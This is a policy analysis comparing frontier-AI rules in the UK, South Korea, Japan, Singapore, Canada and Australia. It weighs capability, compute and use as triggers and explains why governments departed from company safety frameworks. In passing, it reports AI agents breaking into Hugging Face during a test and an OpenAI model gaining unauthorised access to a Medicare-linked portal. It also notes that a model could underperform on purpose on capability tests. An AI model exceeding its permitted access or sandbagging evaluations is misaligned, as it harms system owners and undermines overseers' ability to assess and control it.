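The Financial Stability Board cannot force a bank to do anything, so its recommendations matter only because each member country has a central bank or regulator that can put them into effect. Canada's banking regulator had those powers long before the board existed. But if a technology stability board recommended next year that no company release a model above some level of biological weapons ability without strong safeguards, no Canadian authority could require OpenAI or Cohere to comply. Parliament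 could give that power to the new commission or pass a short law on frontier models alone, but as of early December 2026 ministers had proposed neither.

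## Duties set off by capability, computing power or use

A technology stability board of the kind Canada's prime minister wants would have to decide which models its standards cover, a question officials in all five countries have already faced. Company safety frameworks base their requirements on what a model can do. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act bases them mainly on how much computing power was used in training, while Canada's lapsed bill based them on what people use a system for. This choice can matter more than how strict a duty is, because it determines which developers have a duty.

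### What each trigger measures

| | Capability | Computing power | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How much a model helps with a named harm, or what it can do alone | Total operations spent on training | The task or sector in which somebody applies the system |
| Who measures it | The developer, sometimes with a safety institute or outside tester | The developer, from its plans and hardware logs | The company that sells or runs the system, or a ministry |
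| When it applies | Once there is a trained or partly trained model to test | Before training starts, from an estimate | When somebody puts the system to work |
| What it misses | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out, and harms nobody listed | Dangerous models that needed little computing | Models in training, and misuse outside the listed areas |
| What it catches needlessly | Models that do well on exercises easier than a real attack | Large models that threaten nobody | Trivial tools in a listed area |

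The three triggers differ most in when they can apply. A compute threshold can apply before a model exists, a capability threshold once the developer has something to test, and a rule based on use only once customers are using the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, no customer was using them, so a rule based on use would not have applied.

Capability takes more resources to measure than computing power or use. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations, which are uplift studies where novices carry out a mock version of the main steps of an attack. For a biological weapon, such a study requires volunteers and a laboratory, whereas calculating total computing power mostly takes arithmetic.

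When duties depend on use, a company knows whether it is selling a hiring tool, but it is hard to decide which uses count. Under the September 2025 draft of South Korea's decree, according to the Stimson Center, the ministry would weigh how widely people use a system, how severe and frequent its risks to fundamental rights are, and the features of the application. Three months later, the organisation Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% did not feel ready to comply with the Act. Firms that want a delay have a reason to say they are not ready, but a small company without lawyers may not know whether the law covers it.

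### Three invented systems

These systems are invented, and each is an easy case for one trigger and a hard one for the others.

- *The dangerous model* is a general-purpose chatbot model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. It gives novices real help with biological weapons.
- *The large model* is also general-purpose, but its training took 2×10^26 FLOP, five times as much. No test has found a dangerous ability in it.
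- *The hiring tool* is a small language model trained with 10^21 FLOP that ranks job applicants.

Suppose their developers operate in all five countries and follow every voluntary code that applies to them. The table leaves out general laws on discrimination, privacy and crime, which may also apply. The "typical" framework is modelled on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Regime | Dangerous model | Large model | Hiring tool |
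|---|---|---|---|
| Typical company framework | Strong safeguards, security against theft and a documented safety argument before release | Tests, repeated as the model improves | Nothing |
| UK (voluntary) | UK AISI tests it if the developer agrees; the developer decides what to do | The same | Nothing from UK AISI |
| South Korea (law) | Outside Article 32; transparency rules for generative AI | If it meets the other two conditions: find and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the minister | Risk management plan, explanations, user protection, a human supervisor, five years of records |
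| Japan (voluntary) | Check that it refuses requests about weapons, plus the general checks | The same | General checks, including fairness |
| Singapore (voluntary) | Companies test the applications they build on it | The same | The company sets its own pass mark for bias and tests against it |
| Canada's 2023 code (voluntary) | Assess foreseeable harm, including misuse; safeguards before deployment; outside audit if public | The same measures, scaled to a lower risk | Nothing, because the code excludes narrow tools |
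| Canada's lapsed bill, with the amendments ministers proposed | Legal duties for general-purpose systems | The same | Legal duties for a high-impact use |

South Korea is the only one of the five countries with a law aimed at the most powerful models, and that law requires less of the dangerous model's developer than of the large model's. The dangerous model has only 40% of the necessary training compute, so Article 32 does not apply to it, whatever its other characteristics. The ministry might still suspend the service once it threatened public safety, but no one would have had a duty to tell the ministry about the danger beforehand. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover this model, but an equally dangerous one trained with 8×10^24 FLOP would fall below both thresholds.

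UK AISI tests for this kind of help, so it would have a good chance of finding the problem and would tell the developer. Japan's refusal test and Singapore's application tests would probably miss it, since neither measures the underlying model's knowledge.

Only the company framework specifies in advance what must happen when tests find this ability, but the company can rewrite that framework at short notice.

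The large model is an example of the circularity in the Korean rule, since its developer can use the clean test results to argue that Article 32 does not apply. A less careful developer without test results would find it harder to avoid the duty, which at least gives developers a sensible incentive to test.

The company frameworks don't cover the hiring tool, and South Korea's rules for it are the most demanding. This is reasonable, because an applicant whom software rejects for her age suffers a real harm that no threshold for weapons abilities or training compute could address. The tool used a hundred-thousandth of the computing power specified in Article 32, and a threshold low enough to include it would include almost every language model.

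The triggers can also cover a dangerous system but impose duties that don't address the danger. If an employer in South Korea used the dangerous model to rank applicants, the model would become high-impact AI, with the same duties as the hiring tool. Those duties would protect the applicants, but the model would still help a novice with a pathogen. Kim Sung-won's August 2026 bill would address this gap by letting the state designate a model because of the danger it poses.

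### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Officials who choose a compute threshold assume that the total computing power used to train a model indicates what it can do. Evidence from December 2025 and December 2026 counts against this assumption, at least when the threshold is a fixed number.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In many cases the total was "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The user also relays a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

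Kaplan's statement covers "most" models without naming them. A commenter on the forum guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeded 10^26 operations, but that some earlier Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, did not. Anthropic began releasing Opus models with its ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025. If the guess is right, some models that Anthropic considered risky enough for those safeguards, at least as a precaution, fall below South Korea's threshold.

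Some models could fall above or below the 10^26 threshold depending on how a regulator counts computing power. California's frontier AI law, which also uses 10^26, counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). South Korea's draft notice also counts data preparation. A model measured at 8×10^25 under one method could therefore exceed 10^26 under another, although a model "considerably" below the threshold probably would not.

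The other evidence concerns how fast training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, the researchers looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

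The table applies that rate, and the lowest and highest rates that Ho and colleagues found plausible, to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Time | Central estimate (6× a year) | Slowest (1×) | Fastest (50×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7×10^25 | 10^26 | 2×10^24 |
| After two years | 2.8×10^24 | 10^26 | 4×10^22 |

On the central estimate, the computing power needed for the capability falls below even the EU's line of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. The same sixfold yearly gain in efficiency explains how the dangerous model could exist. Its 4×10^25 operations would do the work of 2.4×10^26 a year earlier, so a developer that had built an equally capable model then would have been well above the South Korean threshold. Three years of such gains since the US executive order of October 2023, the probable source of South Korea's figure,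 would multiply efficiency by 216. A model as capable as 10^26 operations could have produced then might now take about 5×10^23.

These projections are rough because they rest on estimates that Ho and colleagues call "highly uncertain". The estimate depends heavily on *k*, and the three Llama families gave annual gains of 5×, 4× and 20×. Ho and colleagues measured general ability on benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, so the figure may not hold for biology or cyberattacks. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs.

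That last assumption probably makes the table overstate how fast the required compute falls. According to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many innovations help most in very large runs. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If savings shrink as runs get smaller, each year of progress lowers the required compute by less than the year before.

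A small computing total can also understate a model's ability, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model then gains some of the large model's ability without repeating the computing. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the usual relationship between compute and capability might not hold for them. Regulators can't leave them out, and unless the law also counts the computing used to train the large model, distillation is an obvious way around a threshold.

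Officials could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but whether they should depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. One meant to identify only the few companies at the frontier has to rise, because advances in computing and continued investment will take more models over any fixed number. Orrick expects this in California, where the law could come to cover a wider range of developers than lawmakers intended. South Korea's condition that a model use the most advanced technology should help with that problem, but it does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

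### What a compute line does well

California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* helps explain why legislators like to use computing power as a threshold. It lists what the California Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the Act's definitions each year. Among other things, developers should be able to find out whether the law covers them before they start training, if possible. The test should also be simple, and someone other than the developer should be able to check the result.

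Computing power meets the first two criteria well, despite the arguments over what to count. A developer plans a training run months ahead, so it has time to hire staff and prepare its first report.

Compute thresholds are harder to check from outside than they sound. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. An inspector with access to the hardware logs would do better, and so might a cloud provider that knows what it rented out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules, notes that a failed Californian bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers. The law that California did pass covers only developers, which leaves regulators without that second source of information.

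Compute also helps to compare the capabilities of models of the same age. In the equation above, ten times as much compute with the same algorithms adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, to a model's capability score, which is roughly 70% of the gap that Ho and colleagues found between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting. Other things being equal, the biggest training run of the year is still a good place to look for new dangers. Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability.

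A last advantage of using computing power is that a model cannot influence the measurement. It might recognise a test for weapons knowledge and underperform, but it cannot change the number of operations used to train it. The company can still keep that number under the threshold by stopping just short of it or by splitting the work among several models.

These points support using computing power as an easy way to decide which developers to question first, but not as the only condition for a duty to make a model safe.

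Some proposals for international agreements would monitor large computing clusters and let knowledge of algorithms spread freely, on the theory that nobody could use it dangerously without a monitored cluster. In the forum post that relayed Anthropic's clarification, backslashN says Anthropic's figures are "really bad news" for such plans, because small clusters might already be enough. That may be too pessimistic, since a treaty could monitor clusters well below the size needed for 10^26 FLOP, although inspectors would have many more to watch.

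### Where capability tests fall short

A rule triggered by capability instead of computing power would depend entirely on tests that many specialists distrust. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in a call for research proposals that if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

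Like UK AISI's inability argument, company frameworks rely on models failing tests, because companies justify a release partly by arguing that the risk is no higher than some upper bound. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, argues that tests able to set such a bound are becoming scarce. Its suggested remedies include testing models on unsolved problems. Those tests would be hard enough for models to fail, but failure on an open mathematical problem would be very weak evidence about how much a model could help someone work with a pathogen.

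Because hard tests are scarce, companies often announce that they cannot "rule out" a dangerous ability. OpenAI said this about Critical cyber ability in Astra in August 2026, which is different from saying that it had found the ability. A company applying its own policy can choose to be cautious, but in a statute the difference would decide who wins a dispute. If the duty applies when a model has a dangerous ability, the ministry must prove that it does, but if the duty applies when the developer cannot show that the model lacks the ability, the developer carries the burden, much as an oil company does with an offshore safety case. A government that adopts capability thresholds without settling who carries the burden would probably end up in court over its first hard case.

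When tests are weak, the meaning of the large model's clean record also depends on how likely danger was beforehand. To use made-up figures, suppose one in ten models of that size has a dangerous ability, and that the tests miss a third of those models but never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean record is dangerous is then 0.033 ÷ (0.033 + 0.9), or about 3.6%. If only one in a thousand much smaller models is dangerous, the same clean record leaves a chance of about 0.03%, roughly a hundred times lower. So a ministry can sensibly ask more of the large model's developer even after every test has come back negative.

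### Using one trigger to check another

If meeting any one of South Korea's three conditions were enough, Article 32 could cover a dangerous model below the computing-power threshold, but only if someone tested it. Nobody is obliged to test such a model, so the wider rule would depend on voluntary testing, chance discovery or a safety institute with the power to test models without the developer's consent.

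An alternative is to give each trigger its own duty. A developer whose model passed a compute line would have to test it and send the results to the government. If the tests found the model dangerous, the developer would then have to add safeguards or hold it back. The line has to be low enough to include most dangerous models, because those below it would not be tested. If it included 80% of dangerous models and the tests detected 90% of those, the system would find 72% of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9). Perfect tests would raise that only to 80%. A lower line could find more, but companies would have to test more models that turn out to be harmless.

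Critics of South Korea's rule would remove compute altogether. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the American think tank ITIF, calls compute an unreliable predictor of risk, and Anthropic's figures have since strengthened that argument. ITIF wants South Korea's safety institute to test deployed models in high-impact sectors instead, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would be an improvement for the hiring tool, since results in use matter more than paperwork. It would probably miss the dangerous model, because making weapons is not one of the sectors. Any finding would also come after release, which would be too late to do much about an open-weight model.

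California may move in the opposite direction. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report recommends baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. That power would be triggered by how a developer works rather than by the model's size, capability or purpose, which would suit a danger that appears inside a company before it has a product to classify.

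AI companies have also been discussing pretraining loss as a measure. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on this measure. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, which makes this an if-then commitment with an unusual trigger. Better algorithms lower the loss, as does more computing power, so a developer could not stay within the limit simply by training more efficiently.

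Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

None of the five governments has set a threshold for training loss, and few could check one, because companies rarely share the data. South Korea's ministry can demand information under Article 40 of the country's Act, but ITIF wants the ministry to request only what it strictly needs to verify compliance. As long as the law's threshold is based on the number of computing operations, a company could reasonably object that the ministry does not need its loss curve.

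## Why the five governments changed what they borrowed

None of the five governments requires developers to set capability thresholds or to withhold a model that tests show to be dangerous, and each departs from the company frameworks differently. At least four explanations could account for these choices, and each leads to a prediction that can be checked against the record. Australia, which announced a law on frontier AI in November 2026, is a useful sixth case.

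| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| National style of regulation | Each government turns new ideas into the kind of text it usually writes |
| Leverage | Governments whose main developers are foreign regulate the local companies they can reach and ask the developers to cooperate |
| Outside pressure and investment | Texts get weaker after American complaints, or while a government is courting AI companies |
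| Rival source texts | Officials follow another government's text or a standard, so what that text lacks is missing from theirs too |

### Habits of regulation

The political scientist David Vogel compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986). British inspectors negotiated with firms and rarely prosecuted them, while American agencies wrote detailed rules and fought over them in court. UK AISI, which tests models by consent, seems to continue the British style.

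But Britain also has a tradition of formal regulatory powers, and its nuclear and offshore regulators can reject an operator's safety case. A theory that fits both consent and a veto can't explain why ministers chose consent for AI. *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996), by another political scientist, Steven Vogel, further weakens the theory because it found that British governments created new formal rules and regulators as they opened up telecoms and finance.

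Japan fits the explanation best. Its ministries have long steered companies through "administrative guidance", meaning advice and requests without legal force. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 makes compliance voluntary and bars officials from punishing companies that refuse. The AI Promotion Act continues the practice by having the state offer guidance and advice. However, Chalmers Johnson's history of Japan's industry ministry, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), explains that companies used to listen because the ministry also controlled things they needed, such as licences and foreign currency. J-AISI controls nothing that OpenAI or Google needs, so Japan still uses administrative guidance but has lost most of the pressure that made companies follow it.

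A country's usual style of lawmaking predicts the form of its AI rules fairly well but their strictness poorly. South Korea has passed dozens of framework acts, which helps to explain why its AI law leaves so much to decrees and notices. Japan also uses framework acts often, but its AI law, unlike South Korea's, has no article on the most powerful models. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections and carries prison sentences, so the country's gentle treatment of AI companies is a choice rather than a national habit.

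### Foreign developers

Leverage explains Singapore's and Japan's guidance quite well, because most of the companies that officials there can influence build products on models developed by others. This explanation is also consistent with Britain's temporary loss of early access to American models in September 2026.

South Korea passed its law even though most of the developers it might cover are foreign, and it gave itself ways to reach them. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 draft, a foreign company could be required to appoint a local representative because of its size or because officials had asked it for data after an AI incident.

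A fair test of the theory is whether countries with more leverage legislated earlier. By that test, Britain should have legislated before South Korea, because it has a larger economy, Google DeepMind's headquarters and the best-known safety institute. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that the Korean law demands so little, with fines of about US$21,000, that foreign developers have no reason to resist it. But if a weak law and no law both count as signs of low leverage, almost nothing could count against the theory.

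Leverage also changes as other governments act. 김 reports that New York has begun registering the developers that its 2027 law will cover, and that developers already have duties in the EU, California and South Korea. A company that already writes a risk report for California can send something similar to another government with little extra work, so a threat to leave over that requirement would be hard to believe. Governments that legislate later therefore probably need less leverage than those that went first.

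### American trade complaints

Much of the soft law came too early for recent American pressure to have caused it. Singapore released AI Verify in 2022, Canada's code dates from 2023, and J-AISI published its first guides in September 2024. Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. American pressure since then can at most explain why these governments have not made their rules stricter.

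The pressure on South Korea is the best documented:

- On 31 March 2026 the US Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers gave South Korea ten pages, three more than the year before. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes a new section on AI infrastructure, which complains about limits that the science ministry set on bids for high-performance chips.
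- In April the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that the administration wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). Greer's office was investigating them under Section 301, a law that allows the US to respond to unfair trade practices with tariffs.
- In July South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met Greer, ten members of Congress, and companies including Google and Apple in Washington. 박 (2026), in *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'*, reports Yeo's message that Korean digital rules do not discriminate against any country's companies.
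- In October Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, calculated that the average competition penalty on American firms from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the Korean average. Without abuse-of-dominance cases it was three times. The gap does not establish bias by itself, because penalties rise with sales and many of the American firms are very large.
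- In November the US proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods over manufacturing capacity, with a possible rise to 25%. Lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*, reports that Seoul intends to keep its main industrial policies.

These complaints concern online platforms, map data, procurement, competition law and factories, not Article 32. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, found that the 2026 trade report lists the EU's AI Act as a barrier, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions, most of which are meant to build up a local AI industry. The list includes Japan's subsidies and South Korea's procurement practices. So American officials have objected mainly to governments helping their own companies, and a ministry reading the report would find little reason to drop a safety duty.

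South Korea's ministry did not act as the theory predicts either. It brought the Act into force on schedule, and in August 2026, a month after Yeo's trip, it proposed a tighter deadline for reporting incidents. The softer parts of the regime, such as the grace period, fit a domestic aim, since the minister called the decree a cornerstone for making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. South Korea's effort to compete in the AI industry therefore explains more of the text than American demands do.

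Canada is a similar case. The American trade agenda for 2026 lists Canadian digital measures, including the Online Streaming Act, among the issues for a review of the North American trade agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda*. Ministers proposed privacy and online safety bills that threaten American platforms with large fines, but did not regulate frontier models. If fear of retaliation were deciding Canadian policy, it should have stopped those bills first.

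Pressure explains the changes in Britain better than in the other four countries. British ministers reportedly grew wary of upsetting the Trump administration in 2025 and still cite the risk of losing access to American models.

### Texts that other bodies had already written

South Korea's figure of 10^26 operations probably comes from the 2023 US executive order, but the counting method in its draft notice is closer to the EU's, or to California's, than to the order's. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the total. The EU's AI Act counts both fine-tuning and the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

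South Korea's category of high-impact AI is another sign of European influence. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a paper mainly about a diabetes prediction tool, treats the category as equivalent to the EU's high-risk category but finds no Korean counterpart to the EU's list of banned uses. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a company in South Korea may put any system the Act covers on the market if it meets the duties. If the drafters did work from the European model, they kept its high-risk category and left out its bans.

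*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted this kind of borrowing. It argued that other countries are more likely to adopt the EU's blueprint if they share its concerns, if the EU legislates first and if it promotes its rules abroad. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) was more doubtful, noting that the Korean law and the Japanese bill avoided the EU's stricter requirements. Almada declined to give a definite answer on the EU's influence until there was more evidence. South Korea could not have based any borrowing on the EU law's results, because most of that law's duties did not yet apply when the National Assembly voted in December 2024.

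The rival text with the clearest paper trail is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in January 2023 by NIST, the US standards body. Officials have published several "crosswalks", tables that match the parts of one framework with the parts of another. These are the Asian ones in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*:

| Date | What it matches with NIST's guidance |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Singapore's AI Verify |
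| April 2024 | Terms in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business |
| September 2024 | Concepts in the same Japanese guidelines |
| December 2024 | A South Korean guidebook on developing trustworthy AI |
| May 2025 | AI Verify again, this time with NIST's profile for generative AI |

The crosswalk is meant to save companies money. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* notes that a company following one framework can see which parts of the other it has already met. NIST does not endorse the frameworks on its list.

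NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares concepts in NIST's guidance and the Japanese business guidelines across 39 topics, and reports "No differences noted" for 33 of them. One of the six exceptions is attacks on AI systems, where NIST recommends red teaming and the Japanese guidelines only mention the risk. J-AISI published a red-teaming guide in the same month as the crosswalk.

The figure of 33 out of 39 somewhat overstates the agreement. "No differences" means no major conceptual differences. All the topics also come from NIST's material, so the crosswalk cannot show what NIST left out. No topic covers capability thresholds. The closest is risk tolerance, and under NIST's guidance each organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its own tolerance. J-AISI and IMDA also let companies set their own pass marks. This is the best evidence that the gaps in Asian guidance come partly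 from the American source.

Singapore's second crosswalk is evidence against that conclusion. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) matches more than 200 actions in NIST's generative AI profile with checks in AI Verify. One of those actions is to plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, which is close to the "then" part of an if-then commitment in a company framework. IMDA matched it with a single safety check, which it also matched with eleven other actions. Singapore's officials had therefore seen the idea of a halt in an American government document, but they left it out of their later guidance on testing applications.

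Some of these countries also influenced US guidance. AI Verify came out eight months before NIST's framework, and IMDA and NIST began working together while NIST was still drafting. In April 2022 the head of Japan's committee for international AI standards sent NIST comments on its first draft (Sugimura 2022, *Response to NIST Request for Public Comment*). The texts are similar partly because the same specialists contributed to several of them, which is the professional influence that DiMaggio and Powell describe.

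### Studies of many countries at once

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for national AI strategies worldwide and found them in 95 countries. They read 74 that were available in English, recorded whether each contained particular goals, approaches and principles, and charted the totals by year of publication.

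Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. Fewer than 30 include legislation and regulation as an approach, and 15 include national security as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin use "divergence-within-convergence" to describe how governments adopt the same broad language but choose different ways to act on it. The five countries follow the same pattern with frontier AI. All of them endorsed thresholds at Seoul, but only one has since written a threshold for powerful models into law.

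The method cannot show why this happens. It gives a strategy with one sentence on ethics the same mark as one with a chapter, and it leaves out documents not in English, a drawback for anyone interested in Japan or South Korea. Strategies also state ambitions, which are easier to harmonise than duties.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines a narrower instrument, the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. It warns that an instrument can spread without becoming uniform, and that a comparison works only if the categories mean the same thing in each place, which the word "threshold" does not.

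### Australia changes course

Until 2026 Australia's approach looked much like Britain's. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes a plan to rely on existing regulators, advised by a new safety institute. The government had also dropped a proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk uses of AI after two and a half years of consultation, "with almost no explanation", according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

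In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health system. The government learned of it from OpenAI in September and ordered a review. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a law for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists its main duties as independent evaluation of models, security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapid notice of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would also have to keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

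Such a law would establish who judges the evidence and what happens to a developer that fails. British and Japanese guidance leaves both questions open. But the government has not yet said which models count as frontier, and the announcement includes no capability threshold or duty to halt. The disclosure rule would bring company frameworks into Australian law, although California already has a similar requirement, which may be the rule's real source.

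The announcement counts against three of the four explanations. Australia's previously soft style changed within a year. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters there, so the government has little leverage beyond access to its market. Australia was on Greer's list in April, and in July Albanese was still "serious about attracting frontier AI investment", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The fourth explanation, rival texts, fits better because each of the main duties has a precedent abroad, but it would explain only what is in the law, not why the government decided to write one in November.

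The most likely reason is the Medicare breach. The Australian government was the victim, and the company responsible told it three months late, which makes the case for compulsory notice easy to explain to voters. British politicians asked for new powers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system belonged to an American company, and ministers refused. One case is weak evidence that shocks lead governments to change policy, and lobbying or trade threats could still weaken the Australian bill before it reaches Parliament.

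### South Korea's law and Britain's missing one

None of the four explanations predicts that South Korea would have a frontier AI statute and Britain would not. Both governments rely on access to American models, promised at the Seoul summit to work on thresholds, and say they want to lead in AI.

Who controls legislation may partly explain the changes. The Korean Act combines 19 bills introduced after the National Assembly's new term began in May 2024, according to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, and it passed with support from both main parties. Korean lawmakers introduce bills frequently, so bills were available when the parties agreed. In Britain the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so Labour's promise of binding regulation depended on ministers' continued support. When they lost interest, no other bill was far enough along to replace theirs.

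Timing probably mattered as well. South Korea's Assembly voted less than a month before Trump's inauguration, whereas British ministers had planned their bill for 2025. American pressure is more likely to stop a government from introducing a law than to make it repeal one, since a repeal needs its own vote and public justification. Such pressure could therefore explain Britain's delay even though South Korea's Act survived.
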